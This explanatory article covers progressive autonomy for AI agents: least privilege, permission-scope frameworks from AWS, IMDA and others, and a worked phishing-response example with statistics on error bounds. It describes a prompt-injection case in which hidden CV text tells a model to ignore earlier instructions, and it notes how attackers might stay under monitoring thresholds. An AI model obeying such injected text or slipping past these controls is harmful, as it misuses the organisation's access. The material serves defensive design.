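# Progressive autonomy for AI agents: widening permissions only as controls mature

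## What AI agents may do, and why to start with little

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, decide that the customer has a case and send the money. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work, and nearly all of these jobs require access to something that a mistake could damage. Under progressive autonomy, the organisation that runs an agent starts it with few permissions and close supervision, then gives it more freedom in steps. Each step depends on evidence about the agent's behaviour and on working controls to limit, monitor and reverse its actions.

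The main drawback is that a tightly limited agent does less useful work. An agent that may read invoices but not pay them leaves payment to a clerk, and one that must ask before every step takes up some of the time it is meant to save. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026), Mark Ryland and two colleagues at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing company, observe that every tool an agent can reach adds to both its usefulness and its potential risk.

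### How text becomes action

A language model on its own only produces text. The January 2026 edition of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what turns a model into an agent: instructions that define its role, a memory, an ability to plan, tools that reach other systems, and protocols, which are standard formats for communicating with tools and other agents. IMDA issued a revised version in May, drawing on responses from more than 60 organisations, according to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants.

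Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a supplier that a delivery is late. The program that surrounds the model sends the model the request, a list of the available tools and the details each tool needs. The model returns structured text containing the name of the email tool, the supplier's address and the message. The surrounding program recognises this as a tool call and runs the matching code. That code contacts the mail server and presents a credential (a password, key or access token) that proves it may send from the company's account. The server checks the credential and delivers the message. The program then passes the result back to the model as text, the model chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is over.

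A server checks an agent's credential without considering why the model made the request. A credential that lets an agent send one message to a supplier will therefore usually let it send any number of messages, with any content, to anyone, unless someone has narrowed it. What an agent may do depends mostly on the tools and credentials people give it. IMDA sorts tools by the systems they reach, from isolated test environments through an organisation's internal databases to outside services, and by whether they can change information or only read it. Some agents are hard to sort this way because their main tool is a whole computer with a browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do on that computer, so an administrator has no short list of functions to review and remove.

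### Agency and autonomy

An organisation can give an agent more freedom by increasing its agency, its autonomy, or both. Agency is the range of actions the agent is permitted and equipped to take. Autonomy is how far it acts within that range without a person deciding. Aaron Brown and Matt Saner draw this distinction in AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), which sets out four permission levels and recommends "progressive autonomy deployment".

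An agent in a finance department has high agency but low autonomy if it has tools to edit supplier records, raise purchase orders and pay invoices, and an employee must approve each action first. The reverse is an agent that starts up every night, chooses which of the company's web pages to check for broken links, and writes its findings to a single file. Nobody approves its actions, but the worst it can produce is a misleading report.

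IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, a person directs and approves every step. In the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, the agent works without approval and people observe, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

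The two sources define agency and autonomy slightly differently. Brown and Saner count an agent's freedom to work out how to reach a goal as part of its agency, whereas IMDA counts it as part of its autonomy. IMDA's division is easier to use because an administrator can remove items from a list of tools, but can't do the same with the latitude in an instruction such as "use your judgement". It also fits the remedies Brown and Saner propose, which are boundaries and permission systems for agency and oversight for autonomy. An organisation that keeps the two separate can increase one while reducing the other, for example by removing an approval step and shortening the tool list at the same time.

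### Least privilege

The argument for giving a program little access is half a century older than today's agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One was least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage an accident or error can do. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to trace, since fewer programs hold any given privilege.

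Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that a system should refuse access by default and list the exceptions. Their reason is also a reason to start an agent with few permissions. An administrator who forgets to grant a permission soon finds out because the program stops working, but one who forgets to block a dangerous permission may not find out until somebody uses it.

They were writing about shared computers running conventional programs, whose jobs a programmer had fixed in advance. An agent plans as it goes, so the access it needs may change while it works. In 2026 an international group of researchers, AI developers and government bodies, convened by Singapore, agreed on a version of least privilege that allows for this. Under it, an agent's capabilities should stay at the minimum for its current task and context, and that minimum should shift as the task does. Any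 increase needs explicit authorisation, so that the agent does not inherit broad permissions at deployment. An agent that books travel, for example, would be able to read fares and the traveller's calendar while it searches. Once the traveller had picked a flight, it would gain permission to pay that fare only, and it would lose that permission when the airline confirmed the booking.

This is harder to build than a fixed list of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection becomes much more complex when programs can request changes to access while they run. To learn whether a user could read a file, one has to check whether he may read it, whether he may change the rule about who reads it, and whether he may change who changes that rule. An agent has a similar power if its own description of its task unlocks further access. The Singapore group therefore leaves decisions about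 access to the people and systems around the agent. Developers tie permissions to the task, the organisation deploying the agent decides when it needs fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply isolated environments to run it in.

Official guidance in Singapore and China also recommends least privilege for agents, and the Singapore group lists the principle among the field's clearest areas of agreement. But agreement is weaker evidence than measurement, and the group describes its findings as exploratory.

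### Attacks, and what limits them

An agent's own mistakes are one reason to keep its permissions narrow, and prompt injection is another. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

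Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, text that an attacker typed into a web form ran as a command on the database. Programmers can now prevent this by writing queries in which the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, with no built-in line between instructions and data. Training and clever formatting can lower the odds of a successful attack, but he thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate the weakness. This is an unproven judgement about how the technology works, but it is a prudent assumption for anyone deciding what an agent may access.

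David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. A hotel porter acts as a confused deputy when he uses his master key to open a guest's room for a stranger with a convincing story. For an agent with tools, David C says the worst case is whatever would follow from handing the attacker those tools directly. Security engineers call this the blast radius, meaning the most damage that can follow if an agent errs or an attacker takes it over. The more an agent has access to, the larger its blast radius.

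An agent's blast radius depends on its operational boundaries, which are limits on its actions that systems outside the model enforce. A cash machine's daily maximum is a similar limit, because the machine refuses any withdrawal above it, whatever the cardholder's reason. Ryland and his colleagues at AWS call the full set of such limits a "security box" and regard it as the starting point for securing agents. An injected instruction can override a written instruction never to delete files, because the model processes both as text. But if the agent's credential doesn't permit deletion, the agent can't delete files even if it follows the injected instruction.

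One common boundary is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do by restricting the files, programs and networks it can reach. David C cites with approval another approach, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an agent reading email from strangers would have no more power than the strangers do.

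Any single boundary can fail. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose everything, as in a house with a locked door, an alarm and a safe. Brown and Saner recommend controls at the network, application, agent and data layers. Layers help only to the extent that they fail separately. A single point of failure is one component, credential or setting whose failure defeats all of them. For example, if a householder keeps the spare key, the alarm code and the safe's combination together under the doormat, anyone who finds them can get past all three protections.

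### Three claims

Progressive autonomy combines the claims that an agent should start with few permissions, that these should widen only on evidence and with working controls, and that the possible damage should be limited at every stage. A company could act on some of these claims without the others. It could limit the damage without asking for any evidence, by confining an agent to a sandbox and letting it do anything there from the first day. Another company could start an agent with few permissions and lift every restriction after a probation period. That would meet the demand for evidence but leave the possible damage unlimited from then on.

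Starting an agent with few permissions makes sense as long as nobody can reliably predict how it will behave. If tests before deployment could predict its conduct with full access, a narrow start would only sacrifice useful work. The Singapore group thinks such prediction is difficult at present. An objection that is harder to answer is that tight limits can undermine the safety they are meant to provide. Ryland and his colleagues warn that reviewers who must approve every action may be overwhelmed and begin to approve by reflex, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Users can also lose patience and give the agent an administrator's password. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles because protection works only if people apply it routinely and correctly. If cautious deployments led to enough careless approvals and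 workarounds to cause as much harm as generous ones, the case for starting small would be much weaker.

Good conduct under narrow permissions may be a poor guide to conduct under wider ones, which would weaken the case for demanding such evidence. An agent that could only read files has never had the chance to delete the wrong one, and access to payments makes an agent a more attractive target. Reviewers can also misjudge the record. Fintech News Singapore reported that IMDA has warned of automation bias, in which users over-trust systems that performed reliably in the past. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect the reviewers' habits as much as the agent's merits. If agents given wider permissions because of clean records soon caused serious harm, that would be strong evidence against using such records to decide. The requirement for working controls could still stand, since it depends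 on testing the controls rather than predicting the agent's behaviour.

The case for limiting, at every stage, the damage an agent can do would be weaker if the limits did not hold, because agents regularly escaped their sandboxes or one stolen credential opened every layer at once. A single breach would not be enough to show this, since the layers are designed on the assumption that some will fail. The harm that got through would have to be compared with what an agent without limits could have done. The case would also be weaker if models resisted manipulation and avoided serious errors dependably enough to make the limits unnecessary. AWS expects some fixed boundaries to remain for the foreseeable future, even around agents with excellent records, because certain actions have unacceptable consequences, though Ryland and his colleagues leave open that specialised agents might one day guard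 other agents better than fixed rules can.

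## AWS's four levels of permission for agents

The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, which AWS published in November 2025, divides agents into four levels called scopes. An organisation identifies an agent's scope, then applies the security controls for that scope. Brown and Saner show how the scopes differ by using the same example for all four, in which an agent helps find a meeting time and add the meeting to people's calendars.

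### The calendar assistant

In Scope 1, "no agency", an employee asks the assistant for a time to meet a colleague. The assistant searches both calendars, compares the free slots and suggests the best one, and the employee creates the meeting by hand. The assistant follows steps that people set in advance and can only read, so it has no changes to submit for approval. The risks mostly concern information, since an assistant with too much read access could reveal a job interview or hospital appointment on someone's calendar. AWS also warns that prompt injection could make the assistant depart from its fixed steps.

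In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the assistant can also send the invitation. The employee still starts the job, and the assistant must ask before it changes anything important. The new risk is that a change goes through without proper approval, because an attacker bypassed the approval step or the employee clicked without reading. Brown and Saner recommend that approvers prove their identity with more than a password, that the system sign each decision cryptographically, and that approvals expire. A signature can prove who approved an invitation and that nobody has altered the decision since, but not that the approver read the invitation.

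In Scope 3, "supervised agency", the assistant no longer asks for approval. The employee requests a meeting, and the assistant picks a slot and books it. People may step in, but the assistant doesn't wait for them, so an error takes effect before anyone has looked at it and may repeat many times. AWS therefore calls for monitoring during the task and for automatic switches that stop a runaway process. AWS's companion guide for public bodies, *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, places an agent in Scope 3 or above if it can make any change without a person approving that particular change. This includes an assistant that asks before inviting a client but not before inviting a colleague.

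In Scope 4, "full agency", the calendar assistant can book a meeting without a request. For example, a separate AI tool summarises a web conference, and the assistant finds in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday. It then books a time when all six are free. People have set the assistant's purpose and supervise it in general, but no one starts or approves this booking. The assistant can now begin work for a bad reason, such as a mistaken summary or a sentence someone planted in the meeting, and there is no request to check the booking against.

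It is also unclear whose authority the Scope 4 assistant uses. Brown and Saner say it books the meeting under the identity of "the user who is asking for the meeting", but they also say no user directly asked. The assistant's builder has to decide whose permissions it uses. If it uses those of whichever of the six people has the widest access, it can become a confused deputy for the other five.

### How the controls grow

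AWS groups the controls into six security dimensions: identity; protection of data, memory and state; audit and logging; controls on the agent and its model; agency perimeters (limits on what the agent may do); and orchestration (coordination of tools, services and other agents). The table shows the identity and agency-perimeter controls for each of the four scopes.

| Scope | Identity | Agency perimeters |
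|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logins for the user and the connected service, with read-only access to the systems the job needs | Fixed limits, written in beforehand |
| 2 | The same logins, plus proof of who is approving | Changes to limits only with human approval; extra access that expires |
| 3 | A separate identity for the agent, and a way for users to delegate authority to it | Limits that adjust while the agent works, with automatic safety checks |
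| 4 | Repeated checks on identity, and proof that the agent is the genuine one | Limits that adjust themselves to the context |

The identity controls get stricter as the calendar assistant becomes more independent. While it only reads the calendar, the server needs to verify little more than who is logged in. Once it books meetings unasked, it needs its own identity so that the records show whether the employee or the assistant made a booking. A Scope 4 assistant may run for months, during which people change jobs and lose access, so one check at the start is not enough. On its reference page for the matrix, also titled *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS relates these checks to the confused deputy problem.

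AWS's approach to perimeter controls is harder to justify. As an agent gains freedom, its identity checks become stricter but its limits become more flexible. AWS's reason is that fixed limits are too restrictive for an agent solving varied problems. Its reference page adds that a Scope 4 agent must stay within its designed purpose, but a server can only enforce specific rules, not a description of a purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about programs that change access while they run applies here too. Limits that adjust themselves are safe only inside an outer limit that the agent can't change. The AWS guide for public bodies describes such a limit, a maximum set of permissions that no individual policy can exceed. The calendar assistant might then vary how many invitations it sends in a day, up to a number that only an administrator can raise.

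That maximum is a feature of AWS's own access-control service, and AWS sells products that implement much of its advice. The public-sector guide names an AWS service for nearly every dimension, and Ryland and his colleagues at AWS present their recommended controls as already built into Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents. Customers need more controls at each higher scope in the matrix, and AWS has products to sell them at every scope. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and some of the components are open source. But Brown and Saner, who say they drew on work with customers, publish no figures on incidents in each scope, so readers can't check how much harm the extra controls prevent.

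### Starting low and falling back

Brown and Saner advise organisations to begin in Scope 1 or 2 and to advance as their confidence and security capabilities mature. Staff also need this early period to learn how to trace an agent's actions and withdraw its access while its mistakes can do only limited damage. AWS urges particular caution about Scope 4.

Many products start at a higher scope. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. On six business platforms, customers can deploy agents that respond to an event such as a new email and finish the task with no human involved, much like a Scope 4 assistant. Four of the 30 products had no documented way for a user to stop the agent. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have controls that their makers never described. A buyer who wants to start at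 a low scope may still have to check the settings. For example, HubSpot, a business software company, requires approval by default in its agent builder, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

An agent that has moved to a higher scope should also be able to return to a lower one. Under what Brown and Saner call graceful degradation, a system automatically tightens an agent's limits when it detects a security event or unusual behaviour. It may require more approvals, remove some of the agent's actions or switch the agent off. For example, if a Scope 3 calendar assistant that normally sends ten invitations a day sent 200 in an hour, a control outside the model could withdraw the assistant's permission to book without approval, returning it to Scope 2. Employees could still use its suggestions while engineers investigated.

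However, the 200 invitations would already have gone out, and an attacker who sent eleven a day might never set off the alarm. The fallback also needs people who are available to approve actions and still practised at it, and an organisation that stopped requiring approvals a year earlier may not have them.

Brown and Saner do not say what should happen before an agent regains its autonomy. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) does. Ken Huang, who co-chairs an AI safety working group at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, would first have the organisation find the root cause, check its controls and test the agent at the lower level. Security leaders would then have to agree to the change. One of his triggers for tightening limits, a confidence score below 85%, is weaker because Huang describes such scores as the agent's own assessment, and an agent that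 has accepted an attacker's instruction may be entirely confident.

Brown and Saner argue that human work changes rather than shrinks as an agent moves up the scopes. In Scopes 1 and 2, people mainly start tasks and approve actions. In Scopes 3 and 4, they do less of this but much more auditing, and they have more complex controls to build and check. An approver can stop a bad booking before it happens. Without one, somebody has to find it afterwards, which requires good enough records. The guide for public bodies distinguishes logs of what an agent did from logs of why. A log of what the assistant did would show that it booked six people for Friday, while a log of why would show the line in the meeting summary that led to the booking. However, a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its action.

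AWS gives no measurements of this shift in human work from approving to auditing. If auditing took as many hours as approving, the extra autonomy would save no labour. Savings are likely where auditors can check just a sample. Sampling is reasonable for meeting invitations, because people can cancel them, but it is a poor way to supervise payments that nobody can recover.

### Two qualities on one scale

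Brown and Saner treat agency and autonomy as separate, but their comparison gives each scope the same grade for both: none, limited, high, then full. The calendar example doesn't follow this pattern. In Scope 2, the assistant gains the ability to send calendar invitations. In Scope 3, it can do the same things to a calendar as before, but without asking first. The main change in Scope 4 is that it starts by itself.

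A single scale doesn't suit an agent that has a lot of freedom in one respect and little in another. Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that watches a company's payments around the clock and opens its own investigations, but can only flag a payment for a person to review. Its read-only access suggests Scope 1, but its ability to start work unprompted suggests Scope 4. Huang also objects to the name "no agency", since even a read-only agent chooses what to search for and how to combine what it finds. The main danger with the fraud agent is that it gathers too much data, so he would limit it to 100,000 queries an hour and raise an alert if one session touched more than 50,000 customer records.

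Huang's alternative is a three-by-three grid. One axis is whether an agent can read, write or do both, and the other is whether its independence is low, medium or high. An organisation may move an agent along only one axis at a time, and a new agent spends 30 to 90 days in the lowest box. In his sample timetable, a highly independent read-only agent gains write access after a year and simultaneously drops to medium independence. Reducing independence when adding write access is sensible, but AWS's four scopes can't represent that change.

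Huang's method of scoring risk is less convincing. He grades each side from one to three and multiplies the two numbers. The fraud agent scores three, and an agent that can write but needs approval for every action scores two, yet he describes the fraud agent as inherently less risky. Reading a public timetable and reading every customer's bank account would also get the same grade.

Damir Safin and Dian Balta of the Bavarian research institute fortiss raise a more basic objection in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026). They argue that more autonomy should usually come with less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct an agent's errors when it acts without them. They also grade agency more finely than AWS does, with five levels that run from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, to payments and final submissions. They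 consider two uneven combinations of autonomy and agency practical. A "Supertool" can take powerful and often irreversible actions, but a person triggers each step. An "Autonomous Monitor" runs by itself and only reads, for example scanning new laws and posting summaries for staff.

Safin and Balta consider an agent with high levels of both the hardest kind to deploy, and AWS's scopes end with that kind of agent. AWS could reply that the extra controls in Scope 4 make up for the absence of a person. That is plausible for a meeting that people can cancel, but much less so for a legal filing that takes an appeal to reverse. Safin and Balta sketch the relationship without measuring it, but their argument depends only on whether someone can catch and undo an error in time, which an organisation can work out for its own tasks.

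### Grounds for moving up

Scales for dividing control between people and machines are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment from a distance. For language-model agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base five levels on the user's role:

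1. As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only to sign off consequential actions or clear obstacles.
5. As an observer, the user can watch and press an emergency stop, but do nothing else.

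Feng and colleagues use the same research agent, with the same tools, at all five levels to show that autonomy can change while the agent's tools stay the same. Their level numbers don't match AWS's. A calendar assistant that works out the best time alone and then waits for approval is in the second of AWS's four scopes, but it resembles the fourth of Feng and colleagues' five levels. A company that wrote "level 2 agents only" into a contract would need to specify which scale it was using.

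AWS's matrix has no measurable threshold for moving an agent up a level. The move depends only on growing confidence and capability, and confidence can grow simply because nobody has noticed a problem. AWS later proposed granting agents autonomy based on evaluation, one type of operation at a time.

Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the least help it needs determines its level. This would set a threshold for finishing tasks, but an agent that finished every task might still obey a hidden instruction if the tests hadn't included one. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the agent gained a tool or moved to a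 new setting.

*The Agentic Trust Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, goes further towards fixed requirements for agents to earn promotion from "Intern" to "Principal". According to a summary by Agentic Trust, one stage requires at least four weeks with more than 95% of recommendations accepted, and a higher stage requires at least eight weeks without a critical incident. A critical incident sends any agent back to Intern, and changing the underlying model restarts the assessment. These rules are easy to check, but reflexive approvals would inflate the acceptance rate, and eight weeks without a critical incident is weak evidence if the agent handled only a few cases.

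An agent that passes every test still may not warrant wider permissions. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade what an agent can do separately from what it may do, and apply both scales to systems at their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. Under the five Allowed Autonomy Levels, an agent may perform single tasks on command (A1), give advice (A2), act under supervision (A3), pursue goals without approval of each step (A4) or act independently under set policies (A5). An agent's capability sets the highest level it can be given. Reviewers then consider, among other things, whether people can reverse its actions, and choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable.

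One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3 but may only advise, since nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues allow this system to advance one task at a time, starting with tasks whose results software can check and people can reverse. They report no error or incident rates, so the two cases show that a company can use the scales but not whether the lower levels prevented harm. They also give no numerical answer to their question about acceptable risk, leaving it to each organisation's own review.

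## A phishing-response agent and the evidence for widening its permissions

Zheng and colleagues let one ExxonMobil system gain autonomy one task at a time. But even a single task can include actions with very different consequences. One example is removing phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, from employees' mailboxes. When an employee reports a suspicious email, an agent reads it, searches other mailboxes for copies and removes them. The agent can read a legitimate email without changing the mailbox, but deleting one can permanently destroy a contract or a court notice.

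### One row of the Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a 2026 template for security teams, is a table with one row for each job in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. It divides the agent's actions into five classes, and the team picks a level of autonomy for each class:

- Manual: a person does the work and the agent plays no part.
- Advisory: the agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
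- Supervised: the agent acts once a person has approved.
- Conditional: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the agent acts alone, and a person audits afterwards.

A company might fill in the phishing agent's row as follows. The entries here and in the rest of the row are illustrative.

| Class | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Independent | Open reported messages and search mailboxes for copies of them |
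| Write | Conditional | Put a warning label on up to 200 messages per report, and take it off again |
| Send | Advisory | Draft a notice to affected employees, which an analyst sends |
| Spend | Manual | Nothing, since an analyst orders any paid analysis of an attachment |
| Delete | Supervised | Move a message to quarantine after an analyst approves |

The row also names the head of email security, who answers for the agent and is the only person who may raise its levels. The analyst on duty approves removals, and the help desk can restore a message. The remaining risk is that an analyst approves the removal of a genuine message and nobody notices before the quarantine deletes it after 30 days. A new version of the model or two wrong removals in a quarter trigger a review. The row expires after six months.

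If nobody renews the row by its expiry date, every level above supervised drops to supervised. An analyst would then have to approve even the agent's searches, which is inconvenient enough to make someone renew the row or retire the agent. The expiry date helps because the review triggers work only if somebody notices the event.

A change counts as writing if the agent can undo it itself, in the same system, without a saved copy; otherwise it counts as deleting. Adding a warning label is writing because the agent can remove the label. Moving a message to quarantine is deleting, even though the help desk can restore it, because the quarantine is a saved copy that somebody has to maintain. If a team reclassified quarantining as writing, its record would be misleading when the quarantine failed. The team can still cite a working quarantine as a reason to raise the level for deletion.

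Attackers write some of the email this agent reads, so prompt injection is a constant danger. For agents that read untrusted material, the matrix's rule is to keep damaging or irreversible actions at the supervised level or below, or to tighten the limits on them. The administrator also has to enforce the levels in the matrix. For deletion, that means removing the agent's permission to delete and making the email system hold each request until an analyst approves it. Few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run without it. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce a level, the team has to choose a lower one that it can enforce.

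### Recommendations, decisions and outcomes

The head of email security needs evidence specifically about deletion to decide when it can move up from supervised. AWS proposes granting autonomy one type of operation at a time, which depends on a record of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next.

The record needs the agent's recommendation, the analyst's decision and the outcome. Suppose the agent recommends removing a message headed "Updated bank details", an analyst approves, and two days later the finance department asks where a supplier's email has gone. Without the outcome, the record would show this mistaken removal as a success. An outcome can also show that the agent was right, as when an analyst rejects a removal and an employee then types a password into the fake page.

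Under AWS's approach, once the record shows sustained agreement, the organisation stops approving each removal in advance and reviews removals afterwards. It may eventually give the agent full autonomy for that type of operation. Success at removing phishing messages would not justify letting the agent block senders or reset passwords. If the evidence worsens, the organisation requires prior approval again. AWS does not say how many recorded cases are enough.

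The evidence for narrowing the agent's permissions is likely to be thinner than the evidence for widening them was, because reviewers no longer check every removal. Suppose the agent removes 1,000 messages a day and reviewers check a random 5% of them. If ten of a day's removals are wrong, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Over a week of such days, the reviewers would almost certainly find at least one, but by then the agent would have wrongly removed 70 messages.

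GitLab, which makes software-development tools, advises teams to set a success rate that an agent must meet over enough cases before they widen its autonomy. Once the agent has met it, people at regular reviews must explain why its autonomy has not widened. If the permission has an expiry date, they must instead justify renewing it. An expiry date is the safer default for deletion, because the agent loses power if a manager neglects the review.

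### Fixed thresholds for promotion

The promotion rules of the Agentic Trust Framework, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2026, supply numbers that AWS and GitLab leave out. The framework's author, Josh Woodruff, has since agreed to transfer stewardship of it to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance launched. An agent starts as an Intern, which can only read and report. A Junior carries out actions after approval, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal acts independently within its domain. The main requirements for each promotion are:

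| Requirement | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the lower level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | No threshold | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Critical incidents at the lower level | None | None | None |
| Security checks | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | The same, plus penetration testing | The same, plus adversarial testing |
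| Approval | Technical and business owners | The same, plus the security team | The same, plus a risk committee |

The organisation must also define measures of success and, from the Senior level upwards, calculate the return on its investment. A Senior agent may act alone only on types of action the organisation has approved, so a company could use these thresholds together with the matrix's separate levels.

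The accuracy thresholds are low for an agent that deletes email. At 1,000 removals a day, 95% accuracy would mean 50 wrong removals a day, and 99% would mean ten. The Alliance also describes the Senior threshold as accuracy in one place and as the share of recommendations that people accept in another. People can inflate that share by approving recommendations reflexively. The security checks also come late for a phishing agent, since attackers write much of what it reads. At the Senior level, it could remove messages without approval for eight weeks before anyone had to run the adversarial tests.

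The Alliance describes one use of the framework, by an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent spent two weeks as an Intern before becoming a Junior. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The Alliance does not report how many recommendations the agent made or how many approved ones later proved wrong, so the case shows that a team can follow the procedure but not that doing so prevents harm.

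AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that promotes and demotes agents automatically. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 on the accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency of its last 50 actions. The score determines which of four tiers the agent is in. Safety makes up 20% of the total, so AWS also sets a separate minimum for it. Otherwise, an agent with no points for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, enough for the second-highest tier. To move up, an agent must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window, but it drops immediately if its safety score falls below the minimum or the system detects an injection.

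An agent's safety score also depends on how often human operators reject its proposals. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70, but if they approve everything, the score has no cap.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the phishing agent removes 300 messages and a careful check finds no mistakes. The agent may still have a small error rate and have been lucky. If its true error rate is *p*, and each removal is an independent trial, the probability of *n* removals without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

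(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 clean removals, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that wrongly removed 1% of messages would still complete 300 without a mistake about one time in 20. The record therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is any lower. At 1,000 removals a day, a rate below 1% could still mean up to ten errors.

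Stronger claims need much longer records. To support a claim of fewer than one error a day at that volume, the company would need 3,000 clean removals. For fewer than one a month, it would need about 90,000, or three months' work. If the volume of work is steady, a clean quarter is consistent with an average of up to three errors per quarter. One error in 300 removals raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

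The Agentic Trust Framework sets a minimum time at each level but no minimum number of actions. An agent that made only 20 recommendations in its four weeks as a Junior, all correct, would meet the accuracy threshold for promotion to Senior, but its true error rate could be as high as 14%. It would need about 60 consecutive correct recommendations to support accuracy "above 95%" and about 300 to support "above 99%". AWS's 50-action window is also short, because 50 faultless actions show only that the error rate is below about 6%. An agent that removed 1,000 messages a day would fill that window in little over an hour.

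Counting removals can also overstate the evidence. Phishing arrives in campaigns, and an agent that recognises one fraudulent message will probably recognise its copies. If the 300 removals came from 12 campaigns, they may amount to only 12 independent judgements, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 22%. Unnoticed errors also weaken the evidence. If people would discover only half of all wrong removals, 300 removals without a known error support an error rate below 2%, rather than below 1%.

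A team can also mislead itself by waiting for a good run. An agent with a 1% error rate takes about 1,940 attempts on average, or roughly two days at this volume, to make 300 correct removals in a row. A team that promotes an agent after its first such run would therefore promote a mediocre agent almost as surely as a good one. The 3/*n* calculation is valid only if the team fixes the start and length of the trial in advance and counts every removal in it.

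### When the calculation no longer applies

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future messages will resemble those in the trial, but an attacker has reason to make them different. Someone who finds a wording that makes the agent remove genuine warnings from the company's bank can send that wording repeatedly. The agent's error rate might be one in 10,000 on ordinary mail and close to 100% on the attacker's messages. Adding more ordinary mail to the trial would not correct this, because the attacker doesn't choose messages at random.

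Tests with hostile messages help. In AWS's graduated-autonomy system, a new version of an agent can't go into use if it makes even one unauthorised tool call in such a test. Passing shows that the agent withstood the attacks the testers tried, but it does not provide a 95% bound on attacks others may invent.

A model update also invalidates the calculation, because the 300 clean removals came from the old model. The new model may be better on average but still misclassify a kind of message that the old one handled well. AWS advises organisations to repeat their evaluations after model updates, and notes that changes to an agent's instructions, tools or data sources can also introduce new failures. Testers can use the old results to choose cases for the new model, but they have to restart the count of clean removals.

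The task may also change while the agent stays the same. If the company buys a German firm, the agent will begin reading German invoices from suppliers it has never encountered, and its error rate may rise. If a lawsuit begins, the company may have to preserve messages that it could previously have lost without much harm, so each error may be far more serious even if the error rate stays the same.

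### Reducing permissions when evidence lapses

A scheduled review could come months after the company bought the German firm. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that recalculates an agent's permissions whenever a relevant change occurs. The paper treats the validity of evidence and its applicability as separate conditions. After the purchase, a trial of the phishing agent on English email is still valid evidence of how the agent handled English email, but it no longer applies to all the agent's work.

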